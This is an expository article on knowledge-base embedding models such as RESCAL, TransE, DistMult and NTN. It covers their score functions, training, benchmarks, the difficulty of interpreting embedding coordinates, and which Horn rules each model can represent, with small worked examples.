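# Extracting readable rules from knowledge-base embedding models

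## Knowledge bases, embedding models and Horn rules

A knowledge base is a set of facts about entities, such as people, places or words, in a form that a program can search. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The triples form a graph in which entities are points and relations are labelled arrows between them, so a knowledge base is also commonly called a "knowledge graph". *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2020) uses the two terms interchangeably. Examples include Freebase, a large collaborative collection of general facts; WordNet, which covers word senses and the relations between them; and NELL, which holds facts that a program gathered from web pages.

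All of these knowledge bases have gaps. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) notes that more than 66% of the entries for people lack a birthplace in Freebase and in DBpedia, a similar collection drawn from Wikipedia. Embedding models are one way to fill such gaps. They represent every entity and relation by learned numbers, and a formula called the score function turns the numbers for a head, a relation and a tail into a single plausibility score. The predictions can be good, but a reader cannot interpret the numbers directly. Rule distillation is the attempt to recover from a trained model a set of if-then rules that reproduces or explains its behaviour, such as "a person born in a city has the nationality of the country where the city lies".

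The best-known early embedding models are RESCAL (2011), TransE and NTN (both 2013) and DistMult (2014). In 2025 and 2026 researchers still use embedding models to complete knowledge bases, alongside graph neural networks and large language models. Graph neural networks compute an entity's representation from its neighbours in the graph, while large language models can also use the entities' names and descriptions.

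### Missing facts and two ways to ask for them

Take a knowledge base about one family, with eight entities, five relations and thirteen triples:

| Relation | Head → tail |
|---|---|
| born in | Ana → Porto; Ben → Leeds; Clara → Leeds; Dora → Leeds |
| located in | Porto → Portugal; Leeds → UK |
| nationality | Ana → Portugal; Ben → UK; Clara → Portugal |
| parent of | Ana → Clara; Ben → Clara; Dora → Ben |
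| married to | Ana → Ben |

Eight possible heads, five relations and eight possible tails make 320 possible triples, so 307 are absent from the table. Most of those are false, such as (Porto, married to, UK). A few are probably true, since Dora has no recorded nationality, and if Ana is married to Ben then Ben is married to Ana. The table doesn't show which absent triples are true and which are false. An absent triple is merely unobserved, as Gusmão, Correia and colleagues (2018) state explicitly in *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases*, an early paper on rule distillation.

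Link prediction is the task of ranking the entities that could fill the missing place in a triple, as in (Dora, nationality, ?). Triple classification is the task of deciding whether a complete triple, such as (Dora, nationality, UK), is true. The difference matters for rules because a plain if-then rule either derives a triple or does not, while an embedding model produces a score. Gusmão and colleagues worked on classification and left link prediction for future work.

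### Four score functions

In the formulas below, h and t are the vectors of the head and tail entities, each a list of d numbers. An entity has the same vector whether it is the head or the tail of a triple. The models differ mainly in what they store for a relation.

RESCAL, which Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011) introduced in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, stores a matrix M with d rows and d columns for each relation. Its score is

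f(h, r, t) = hᵀ M t,

where the superscript T turns the column h into a row so that the product comes out as one number. Written out, the score is the sum of hᵢ Mᵢⱼ tⱼ over all pairs of positions i and j. The entry Mᵢⱼ therefore sets how much the i-th number of the head and the j-th number of the tail, taken together, count for or against the relation.

TransE stores only a vector r for each relation, and Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, treat that vector as a movement. If the triple holds, then starting at the head and adding r should lead close to the tail:

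f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖.

The bars denote length, either the straight-line length (L2) or the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates (L1). Bordes and colleagues use the distance itself, so a lower value is better. The minus sign makes a higher score better for every model. It follows *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (Wang, Gemulla and Li, 2018), which also squares the length.

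DistMult is RESCAL with a diagonal matrix, whose entries off the main diagonal are all zero. Yang, Yih and colleagues chose this form in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014) to reduce the number of parameters. The score becomes the sum of hᵢ mᵢ tᵢ, where mᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry. Swapping head and tail leaves that sum unchanged, so DistMult gives (Dora, parent of, Ben) and (Ben, parent of, Dora) the same score.

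The neural tensor network, or NTN, of Socher, Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion*, is the largest of the four:

f(h, r, t) = uᵀ tanh(hᵀ W t + V[h; t] + b).

For each relation, W is a tensor, a stack of k matrices called slices. Each slice yields one number, as RESCAL's matrix does, so the first term is a list of k numbers. In the second term, [h; t] is the head vector stacked on the tail vector. Multiplying it by the matrix V, which has k rows and 2d columns, gives k more numbers, to which head and tail contribute separately. The vector b adds a constant to each of the k sums. The function tanh maps each sum to between −1 and 1, and the vector u weights the results and adds them up. With one slice, no tanh, and V and b at zero, NTN reduces to RESCAL's formula. Socher and colleagues also build an entity's vector by averaging the vectors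 for the words in its name, so that "Bengal tiger" and "Sumatran tiger" share part of their representation.

The last column below uses d = 100 for all four models and, for NTN, the four slices that Socher and colleagues used.

| Model | Stored per relation | Numbers per relation | At d = 100, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | vector r | d | 100 |
| DistMult | diagonal of M | d | 100 |
| RESCAL | matrix M | d² | 10,000 |
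| NTN | W, V, b and u | kd² + 2kd + 2k | 40,808 |

### Two scores by hand

Suppose d = 2 and TransE has these invented vectors: Ben = (1, 2), UK = (3, 2), Portugal = (0, −3), and nationality = (2, −1). (TransE training gives every entity vector length 1, but whole numbers make the arithmetic easier.) For (Ben, nationality, UK), adding the head and relation vectors gives (3, 1). Subtracting UK leaves (0, −1), which has length 1, so the score is −1. For (Ben, nationality, Portugal), the same steps leave (3, 4), which has length 5, so the score is −5 and the model ranks Portugal below UK.

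A RESCAL model would learn entity vectors of its own, but the same ones will do. Let the matrix for nationality have first row (1, 0) and second row (2, −1). The score of (Ben, nationality, UK) is then

1·1·3 + 1·0·2 + 2·2·3 + 2·(−1)·2 = 3 + 0 + 12 − 4 = 11.

Replacing UK with Portugal gives a score of 6. The reversed triple (UK, nationality, Ben) scores 3, so this matrix distinguishes the two directions. Changing the off-diagonal 2 to 0 makes the matrix diagonal, as DistMult requires, and both directions then score −1. The scores of 11 and −1 cannot be compared across models because each model has its own scale.

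### Training and thresholds

A knowledge base lists true facts and almost never false ones, so training needs a substitute for falsehoods. The usual one is the corrupted triple: take a recorded triple and replace its head or its tail with a random entity. The training program then adjusts the vectors so that the recorded triple outscores the corrupted one by at least a margin γ (gamma). For each such pair it reduces the loss

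max(0, γ − f(recorded) + f(corrupted)).

With γ = 1 and the TransE vectors above, comparing (Ben, nationality, UK) with (Ben, nationality, Portugal) gives a loss of max(0, 1 + 1 − 5) = 0. Their scores are already far enough apart, so this pair doesn't change the vectors. If the vector for Leeds is (4.5, 1), then (Ben, nationality, Leeds) scores −1.5 and the loss is 0.5, so the program shifts the vectors slightly to widen the gap between the scores. It repeats this over many batches of triples, and Bordes and colleagues stop training when performance on a separate validation set is best.

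Randomly corrupting a triple can produce a true fact. Replacing Ben with Dora in (Ben, nationality, UK) gives (Dora, nationality, UK), which is absent from the knowledge base but probably correct, and training then pushes its score down. The original form of RESCAL has a related problem. Nickel and colleagues filled a table with 1 for each recorded triple and 0 for every other, rather than sampling corrupted triples, and fitted the scores to the whole table by least squares, with a penalty on large parameters. In the family example, all 307 absent triples would be zeros.

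Turning a score into a yes or no requires a threshold. Socher and colleagues set one for each relation, using development data that the model had not trained on, half of it true triples and half corrupted. For Freebase, they made the corrupted triples only with entities that had appeared in the same position, so the false triples included (Pablo Picasso, nationality, United States) but not easier ones like (Pablo Picasso, nationality, Van Gogh). If the threshold for nationality in the family example is −1.2 and training has placed Dora at (1, 2.5), then (Dora, nationality, UK) scores −0.5 and is classified as true, while (Ben, nationality, Leeds) scores −1.5 and is classified as false. On Freebase test data, NTN classified 90.0% of triples correctly, against 87.7% for a model with RESCAL's score function.

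A distilled rule set also has to match the model's thresholds, because changing a threshold changes which triples the model accepts even if every vector stays the same.

### Measuring link prediction

Link prediction needs no threshold. For each test triple, the evaluator removes the tail, scores every entity in its place and records the rank of the correct one, then does the same for the head. Bordes and colleagues proposed the now usual "filtered" version, which first removes any other entity that would also form a known triple. Without the filter, if the test triple named one of Dora's children, ranking another of her children higher would lower the model's score.

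Two summaries of the ranks are common. Hits@k is the share of test questions for which the correct entity ranks in the top k, most often the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank. If the correct entities have ranks 1, 2 and 10, Hits@10 is 100%, Hits@1 is 33%, and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Both measures need a convention for ties. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) compares putting the correct triple at the top, at the bottom or at a random place among the triples with the same score. Rule sets need such a convention too, since a single rule may derive several candidate answers with no basis for ranking one above another.

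A larger formula does not guarantee better ranks. When Yang and colleagues trained the models in one common set-up on FB15k, a sample of Freebase, NTN reached a Hits@10 of 41.4%, RESCAL's formula 51.9%, TransE 53.9% and DistMult 57.7%. They suspected that NTN had overfitted, or fitted the training facts too closely to generalise. Training also matters a great deal. In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, Toutanova and Chen got 79.7% on FB15k with DistMult's score function, a different loss and many more corrupted triples for each true one.

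### Horn rules and their confidence

A Horn rule is an if-then rule with one or more conditions and exactly one conclusion. Yang and colleagues give an example that fits the family, here with the family's relation names:

born in(x, y) ∧ located in(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z).

The letters are variables for any entity, and ∧ means "and". The conditions form the body of the rule, and the conclusion is its head. The head of a rule is a whole statement, unlike the head of a triple, which is an entity. This rule is also a path rule, because its body is a chain of relations that leads from x through y to z, and x and z are the entities in the conclusion. A path may also follow a relation backwards. The rule "parent of(y, x) ∧ nationality(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z)" goes from a child back to a parent and on to the parent's country. Other Horn rules, called rules with constants, name a particular entity,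 as in "nationality UK implies speaks English".

Two counts show how well a rule fits the recorded facts. Support is the number of pairs (x, z) for which the body and the conclusion both hold in the knowledge base. Confidence is the support divided by the number of pairs for which the body holds. For the birthplace rule, the body holds for four pairs:

| Pair (x, z) | Is nationality(x, z) recorded? |
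|---|---|
| Ana, Portugal | yes |
| Ben, UK | yes |
| Clara, UK | no; Portugal is recorded |
| Dora, UK | no; no nationality is recorded |

The rule has a support of 2 and a confidence of 2/4, or 0.5. Clara and Dora both lower the confidence, but only Clara's case is evidence against the rule, and it is weak evidence because people can hold two nationalities. AMIE, a program that mines rules directly from facts, offers a variant of confidence that leaves out people with no recorded nationality. This variant assumes that if a knowledge base lists one nationality for a person, it lists them all. Leaving out Dora raises the confidence to 2/3.

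Confidence measures how well a rule fits the facts. Rule distillation also requires comparing the rules with the trained model, which may itself be wrong about the facts. Gusmão and colleagues therefore report both fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules' predictions match the model's, and accuracy, the share in which the rules' predictions match the data.

### Five benchmark datasets

Most experiments use a few standard samples of Freebase, WordNet and NELL. The counts below include training, validation and test triples, but not artificial negatives.

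| Dataset | Contents | Entities | Relations | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | general facts from Freebase | 14,951 | 1,345 | 592,213 |
| FB15k-237 | FB15k without near-duplicate and inverse relations | 14,541 | 237 | 310,116 |
| WN18RR | WordNet relations without inverses | 40,943 | 11 | 93,003 |
| FB13 | facts about people from Freebase | 75,043 | 13 | 345,873 |
| NELL186 | the 186 most frequent relations in NELL | 14,463 | 186 | 41,134 |

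Bordes and colleagues built FB15k, which turned out to be too easy. Toutanova and Chen found that for 80.9% of its test triples, the training data already linked the same two entities by some other relation. A simple model that used only these direct links and how often each entity occurs with a relation reached a Hits@10 of 87.0%, higher than every embedding model in their comparison. They removed the redundant relations to make FB15k-237, on which the embedding models did better than the simple model. Dettmers and colleagues found the same flaw in WN18, an earlier WordNet sample, where a test triple was often the reverse of a training triple. For example, if a is a hyponym (a narrower term) of b, then b is a hypernym (a broader term) of a. This is a Horn rule with a single condition, and a model built on such inverse rules matched the best published results on both WN18 and FB15k. Dettmers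 and colleagues made WN18RR to correct the flaw. High agreement between short rules and an embedding model on FB15k is therefore weaker evidence for a distillation method than the same agreement on FB15k-237.

FB13 comes from Socher and colleagues. Every head in it is a person, and every tail comes from a fixed list of answers for its relation, such as two for gender and 188 for nationality. They dropped six relations from the test set, including spouse and place of birth, because they considered them too hard to predict from the other facts. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2015) assembled NELL186 for *Semantically Smooth Knowledge Graph Embedding*. It is sparse, with fewer than three triples per entity. Even these samples have far too many possible triples for anyone to inspect. Gusmão and colleagues count about 39 billion for NELL186 and 73 billion for FB13.

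## Why the numbers in an embedding have no readable meaning

In a trained model, the vector for Ben is a list of perhaps 100 unlabeled decimals. A reader could try to label them, for example by noticing that the seventh number is high for most British people, but four obstacles make this hard. The axes can be arbitrary, so the seventh number could have been completely different without changing the predictions. A single property tends to spread over many coordinates. There are too many numbers to read. Finally, a reader who understands a coordinate still has to connect it to the entities and relations in the knowledge base, because a coordinate is not itself a fact about anyone.

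### Arbitrary axes

RESCAL is the clearest case. Let Q be any invertible matrix with d rows and d columns, meaning that another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace every entity vector e with Qe and every relation matrix M with Q⁻ᵀ M Q⁻¹, where Q⁻ᵀ is the transpose of Q⁻¹. The score of any triple becomes

(Qh)ᵀ (Q⁻ᵀ M Q⁻¹) (Qt) = hᵀ (Qᵀ Q⁻ᵀ) M (Q⁻¹ Q) t = hᵀ M t,

because the products Qᵀ Q⁻ᵀ and Q⁻¹ Q are both the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The parameters have changed but the scores haven't, so every ranking and every yes-or-no verdict stays the same too.

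The table below shows this for two coordinates and a 45-degree rotation. The rows of Q are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded to two decimal places.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| h | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| t | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| M, first row | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| M, second row | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Score hᵀ M t | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the new matrix by the new t gives (0.71, 0.71), and the dot product of that with the new h is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which matches the last entry. Before the rotation, it is easy to see from the matrix that the relation depends only on the head's first number and the tail's second. After the rotation, all four entries of the matrix matter, and two of them are negative. Both sets of numbers describe the same model, so neither reading is more correct.

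Training narrows the choice somewhat, because it usually includes L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squares of all the parameters. If Q doubles every entity vector, each relation matrix shrinks to a quarter of its size and the total penalty changes, so some scales give a lower penalty than others. A rotation changes neither the length of a vector nor the sum of squares in a matrix. L2 regularisation therefore does not rule out rotating (or reflecting) RESCAL's embeddings, and a rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 independent angles.

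Rotating all the vectors in TransE with straight-line distance also leaves its scores unchanged. In the earlier example, Ben = (1, 2), nationality = (2, −1) and UK = (3, 2), and the score was −1. A quarter turn gives Ben = (−2, 1), nationality = (1, 2) and UK = (−2, 3). Head plus relation minus tail is now (1, 0), which has length 1, so the score is still −1. Adding the same vector, such as (10, 10), to every entity also preserves the scores, because the head's shift cancels the tail's. In practice, the rule that entity vectors have length 1 excludes this shift but not rotations. In the L1 version of TransE, rotation can change the score. The difference (0, −1) has an L1 length of 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (0.71, −0.71), with an L1 length of 1.41. Only reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs preserves every L1 length.

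DistMult comes closest to having fixed axes, because it stores each relation as a diagonal matrix and rotating the axes generally breaks that form. For example, rotating the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 by 45 degrees produces a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, which DistMult cannot store. The coordinates can still be reordered, or rescaled by multiplying the i-th number of every entity by c and dividing every relation's mᵢ by c², without changing any score. Two coordinates can also be mixed if their weights are in the same proportion for every relation. Wang and colleagues point out that DistMult is equivalent to INDSCAL, a decomposition that Carroll and Chang published in 1970. Even fixed axes have no labels, so a reader may know that the twelfth coordinate is a real feature of the model's formula without knowing what that feature is.

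NTN allows the same changes of coordinates as RESCAL, provided that the matrix V changes along with the slices. The slices can also be put in any order, and because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of everything that belongs to one slice, including its entry in u, does not change the score. Four slices have 24 possible orders and 16 combinations of signs, so each relation has 384 equivalent versions even before any rotation. The tanh function also makes the effect of each number depend on all the others. Raising a slice's sum from 0 to 1 raises its output by 0.76, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.004. A large entry in a slice may therefore affect the score a great deal for one pair of entities and hardly at all for another.

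### One property in many coordinates

Fixed axes would be more useful if each stood for one property, but ordinary training does nothing to encourage that. The loss depends only on scores, and a model can represent "British" just as well with a diagonal direction as with a single coordinate. It can also represent more properties than it has coordinates. Suppose three properties have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An entity whose first coordinate is −0.5 might have the second property or the third, and only the other coordinate shows which. An entity with both ends up at about (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of the first property. This works well only if entities seldom have several of the properties at once.

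According to the "superposition hypothesis", which *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) summarises in a study of text retrieval, neural networks can encode more features than they have dimensions because few features are active at a time. Knowledge-base embedding models face a similar shortage of dimensions. FB15k-237 has 237 relations, each of which can sort entities into many groups, such as one for every nationality, but a typical model has only a few hundred coordinates. In *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, Jain, Domingues and colleagues find no clear correspondence between the aspects of an entity and the dimensions of its vector. They attribute this partly to the data, since entities differ in the type and number of their connections.

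*Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Chandrahas, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an ordinary model of FB15k-237. The five entities with the highest values on one randomly chosen coordinate are jurist, pipe organ, USA, Lions Gate Entertainment and UK.

### Too many numbers

The earlier counts of numbers per relation, from 100 in TransE to 40,808 in a four-slice NTN, leave out the entities. The table below gives the totals for FB15k-237, again with 100 dimensions. The NTN row assumes one vector per entity instead of averages of word vectors.

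| Model | Numbers for entities | Numbers for relations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE or DistMult | 1,454,100 | 23,700 | 1,477,800 |
| RESCAL | 1,454,100 | 2,370,000 | 3,824,100 |
| NTN, four slices | 1,454,100 | 9,671,496 | 11,125,596 |

A RESCAL score is the sum of 10,000 products, and a handful of them don't necessarily dominate. Reading the sum at one product per second would take nearly three hours.

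Size is probably the least fundamental of the four obstacles. Gusmão and colleagues remark that an experienced statistician may find a very large logistic regression easy to understand. Each weight in such a model usually belongs to a named input, like age or income. TransE uses only 100 numbers for "nationality", but the statistician couldn't interpret them because they have no such names.

### From coordinates back to facts

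DistMult's score is a sum with one term per coordinate, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each coordinate contributes. Suppose that (Dora, nationality, UK) scores 5.0 and that the 28th term supplies 4.1 of it. Knowing this doesn't help a person understand why the model predicts that Dora is British. Gusmão and colleagues use the same example of "dimension 28" to argue that an explanation has to be expressed in terms of entities and relations, which a user can understand.

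Popular general-purpose explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP have the same problem. They estimate how relevant each part of the input was to the output, but the inputs to a score function are themselves learned numbers with no readable meaning. Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *From Latent to Lucid* that relevance scores for these numbers give minimal insight into a prediction.

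Part of the reason is that the evidence for a prediction affects the embeddings during training and isn't part of the score itself. The score of (Dora, nationality, UK) uses only the numbers for Dora, nationality and UK. Dora's birth in Leeds helped to move her vector to its present position during training, but it doesn't appear in the formula. No term of the score therefore corresponds to the body of the rule "born in(x, y) ∧ located in(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z)". Even if coordinate 28 turned out to mean "British", it would show only that Dora's vector marks her as British, not which facts led to that.

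### Attempts to make coordinates readable

Some researchers have changed the training to make individual coordinates easier to interpret. One simple method is to forbid negative numbers in entity vectors. Positive and negative contributions then cannot cancel inside a vector, which tends to favour vectors with a few large entries. The constraint also excludes most rotations, including the 45-degree rotation in the RESCAL example above, which turned (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71).

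Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints*, applied this to ComplEx, a relative of DistMult in which every coordinate is a complex number with a real and an imaginary part. After each training step, they clipped both parts of every entity's coordinates to the range 0 to 1. They used DB100K, a sample of DBpedia with 99,604 entities, each with a single type label. For each coordinate, they took the entities with the highest values and calculated the entropy of their types, which measures how mixed the group is. A group of only reptiles has an entropy of 0, and an even split between reptiles and wine regions has an entropy of 1 bit. Average entropy was consistently lower with the constraint than without it. In plots of 120 entities from four types, taken from a model that also had constraints on its relations, each entity had only a few active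 coordinates, and entities of the same type tended to share them.

Making the embedding more readable did not reduce accuracy much here. On DB100K the non-negative model's MRR rose from 0.242 to 0.298, although Hits@10 fell slightly, from 44.0% to 42.6%. *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* (2018) also reports that non-negative entity vectors did not reduce the performance of a different model on WN18 and FB15k. Purity of types is a limited kind of meaning, though, because it helps a reader see that an entity is a reptile, for example, which the knowledge base usually records anyway.

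Chandrahas and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a meaning in individual coordinates. They used the word-intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models (programs that sort words into themes). For each coordinate, the experimenter takes the five entities with the highest values, adds the entity with the lowest value as an intruder, and shuffles the six. If the coordinate has a recognisable meaning, a person should be able to pick out the intruder. Three annotators judged each of 25 randomly chosen coordinates, and the majority decided the result.

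The base model is simple, with one vector for each entity and two for each relation. Its score is the dot product of the head vector with one relation vector plus the dot product of the tail vector with the other. (A dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and sums the results.) The modified version adds a loss term that pushes the dot product of any two entity vectors towards the entities' pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often they appear together in text than they would by chance. The text data contains about 3.7 million triples.

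| FB15k-237, 100 dimensions | Base model | With text term |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found by people | 12% | 84% |
| Intruder found automatically | 6% | 66% |
| MRR | 31.6% | 30.4% |
| Hits@10 | 48.3% | 46.8% |
| Triple classification accuracy | 63.2% | 67.6% |

Random guessing would find the intruder in one case out of six, or 17%. Annotators did no better than chance on the base model's coordinates, finding the intruder in 3 out of 25 cases, but they found it in 21 out of 25 for the modified model. The automatic result is weaker evidence than the human one because the automatic test identifies the intruder with the same text statistics used in training.

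It is less clear that the method gave meaning to the coordinates themselves. Every part of its loss depends on dot products or lengths, and a rotation preserves both. The loss would therefore be the same if any other set of perpendicular directions replaced the 100 coordinates. More likely, entities that occur together in text now have similar vectors, so the top five entities along almost any direction are related. The published examples fit this explanation. One of five randomly selected coordinates has Juris Doctor, business administration, biology, psychology and Bachelor of Science at the top, and another has five academic degrees. Separate, natural categories would probably not overlap so much.

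Another option is to name the coordinates in advance. Garcia-Olano, Onoe and colleagues (2022), in *Intermediate Entity-based Sparse Interpretable Representation Learning*, use entity vectors in which each position is a fine-grained type and each value is the predicted probability that the entity has that type. Further training for a particular task makes such vectors more accurate but destroys the meanings of the positions, so they try to gain the accuracy while keeping the meanings. Jain and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and derive a second set of vectors from it, whose dimensions stand for aspects a user has chosen, such as a person's birthplace. They intend these vectors as a complement for tasks like clustering, not as competitors at link prediction. The new dimensions can show what information an entity's vector contains, but not how the original score function uses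 it.

Much recent work on readable features relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. They look for directions rather than axes, so they would still work if the space were rotated. Subramanian and colleagues applied the method to word vectors in 2018, as *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recounts, and others later used it to find highly interpretable features in language models. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies it to recommender systems, whose matrix factorisation is closely related to RESCAL. No comparable study of RESCAL, TransE or NTN appears to have been published. A sparse autoencoder would have less data to learn from in these models, because a model of FB15k-237 has only 14,541 entity vectors, whereas a language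 model produces new internal vectors for every passage it processes.

### Do clusters and neighbours make embeddings interpretable?

A natural objection is that nobody needs to read individual coordinates. If similar entities lie close together, a person can understand a vector by looking at its neighbours, which stay the same when the whole space is rotated.

Plots of embeddings seem to support this. Yang and colleagues plotted 189 Freebase relations with t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping nearby points close where possible. DistMult's relations formed sensible groups. For example, the relation for a film's release region was near the one for its country. TransE's plot was harder to interpret, although both models learned from the same facts. For entities, *Integrating Knowledge Graph embedding and pretrained Language Models in Hypercomplex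 Spaces* (2022) shows universities and languages from FB15k-237 in separate clusters. These two types are easy to separate because they take part in quite different relations. An earlier study that Jain and colleagues summarise found that entities of the same type cluster consistently only for the most basic types, such as person and organisation.

*Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* (Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how well similarity in the graph matches nearness in the embedding. It defined two entities as similar if the knowledge base contains similar statements about them. In the family example, Dora has two facts and Clara has four. They share one, birth in Leeds, out of five distinct facts, so their similarity is 1/5. A second version compares two-step paths, such as living in some city in Germany. For every entity, Hubert and colleagues compared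 the ten most similar entities in the graph with the ten nearest in the embedding. The score is 1 if the two lists are identical and in the same order, and 0 if they have no entities in common. CoDEx-S in the table is a small sample of Wikidata with 2,034 entities.

| Model | FB15k-237, direct facts | FB15k-237, two-step paths | CoDEx-S, direct facts | CoDEx-S, two-step paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
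| TransE | 0.178 | 0.050 | 0.266 | 0.210 |
| DistMult | 0.245 | 0.131 | 0.511 | 0.205 |
| RESCAL | 0.269 | 0.081 | 0.193 | 0.176 |

Random lists would score below 0.001 on FB15k-237, so the embeddings preserve some of the graph's structure. But most of an entity's nearest neighbours are not those a reader of the facts would expect. Scores also vary with the kind of entity. On a sample of the knowledge base YAGO, TransE scored 0.636 for Spanish municipalities and 0.325 for music playlists, while RESCAL scored 0.236 and 0.350. A reader also can't tell from a list of neighbours how they are similar to the entity. For musical groups in the same sample, genre accounted for 85% of what TransE's neighbours had in common, so those neighbours may do little to explain a prediction about where a band was founded.

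In RESCAL, the invariance above also means that the predictions alone don't determine which entities are neighbours. For example, if three entities are at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the first is at a distance of 2 from the second and 3 from the third. If we double the first coordinate of every entity and adjust the relation matrices to compensate, all scores stay the same, but the distances become 4 and 3, so the third entity is now the nearest to the first. Regularisation does select one arrangement, but it does this by penalising large numbers, which has nothing to do with similarity.

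Retraining also changes which entities are near each other. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained each model five times, changing only the random seed. They compared nearest neighbours because these stay the same when an embedding space is shifted, rotated or rescaled. DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 was nearly the same across runs, with a mean of 0.312 and a standard deviation of 0.002, but two runs shared on average only 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. Arbitrary axes cannot explain this difference, so the runs had learned different arrangements of the same facts. For most combinations of model and dataset, two runs also gave the same top answer to only about 60% of the test questions or fewer, though TransE runs agreed on 80% or more. Running the same seed on a different graphics processor caused a similar amount of disagreement. Rules that describe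 one trained model well may therefore describe a retrained version badly.

Neighbours can still help explain a prediction. Wehner and colleagues begin with the training triples closest to a prediction in the embedding space, then search the knowledge base around them for patterns of relations that separate true pairs of entities from corrupted ones. The patterns they report to the user contain relations and entities but no coordinates.

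## Which rules an embedding model can represent

A rule can describe a trained model exactly only if the model's score function can satisfy it. TransE, for example, can represent marriage as symmetric only if it also represents everyone as married to themselves. A rule set that includes the symmetry but not the self-marriages is therefore only an approximate description of a TransE model, however well it fits the facts.

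### What it means to capture a rule

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, treat a relation with a score threshold as a region. If an entity vector has d numbers, a head and a tail together form a point with 2d coordinates, and the region is the set of points whose scores reach the threshold. A model captures a rule if, for every choice of vectors for x, y and z, it accepts the conclusion whenever it accepts the whole body. These choices include vectors that no current entity has, so the rule also covers entities added later.

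Checking a rule only on the current entities would be a much weaker test, because a model can pass it just by storing the table of facts. Wang and colleagues prove that RESCAL can reproduce any ranking of entity pairs if it has as many coordinates as there are entities. Their construction gives each entity its own coordinate and stores the desired score of every pair in the relation's matrix. This model obeys any rule that the table obeys, but a new entity need not follow the rule.

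*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) distinguishes two ways that a type of model can capture a rule pattern. The model captures the pattern "exactly" if some setting of the relations' parameters makes the rule hold for all entity vectors, and "universally" if every setting does. Universally captured rules follow from the model's formula, so they hold whatever the training data contain.

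*BoxE* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020) also requires that the setting introduce no unwanted rules. Without this condition, a model that accepts every triple would capture every Horn rule.

### Five patterns in three models

The table applies these definitions to five common patterns. TransE has one column for zero error, where it accepts a triple only if h + r equals t exactly, and one for a tolerance θ, where it accepts any triple in which h + r is within distance θ of t. This tolerance is the same as a score threshold of −θ.

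| Pattern | TransE, zero error | TransE, tolerance θ | DistMult | RESCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: r₁(x, y) ⇒ r₁(y, x) | only if x and y coincide | only if every entity is related to itself | always | yes |
| Inversion: r₁(x, y) ⇒ r₂(y, x) | yes | yes | only if r₁ also implies r₂ | yes |
| Hierarchy: r₁(x, y) ⇒ r₂(x, y) | only if r₁ = r₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection: r₁(x, y) ∧ r₂(x, y) ⇒ r₃(x, y) | only trivially | yes | yes | yes |
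| Composition: r₁(x, y) ∧ r₂(y, z) ⇒ r₃(x, z) | yes, but in either order | if θ₃ is large enough, but in either order | not usefully | not usefully |

**Symmetry.** DistMult gives (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) the same score, so all its relations are symmetric, including "parent of". An exact rule set for a DistMult model must therefore contain "parent of(x, y) ⇒ parent of(y, x)", even though that rule is false. Morris and colleagues prove a related result for graph neural networks that use a symmetric score function as their last step: for every rule that concludes r(x, y), the same body also yields r(y, x). RESCAL can represent both symmetric and asymmetric relations, because a relation is symmetric if its matrix equals its own transpose and generally not otherwise. In TransE at zero error, h + r = t and t + r = h together give 2r = 0, so r = 0 and h = t. If the model fits both "Ana is married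 to Ben" and "Ben is married to Ana" exactly, Ana and Ben have the same vector, and the model must give them the same nationality.

TransE can represent an **inversion** rule, in which r₁(x, y) implies r₂(y, x), by setting r₂ = −r₁. RESCAL can do so by using the transpose of r₁'s matrix for r₂. DistMult gives r(x, y) and r(y, x) the same score, so if "parent of(x, y)" implies "child of(y, x)" in the model, then "parent of(x, y)" also implies "child of(x, y)".

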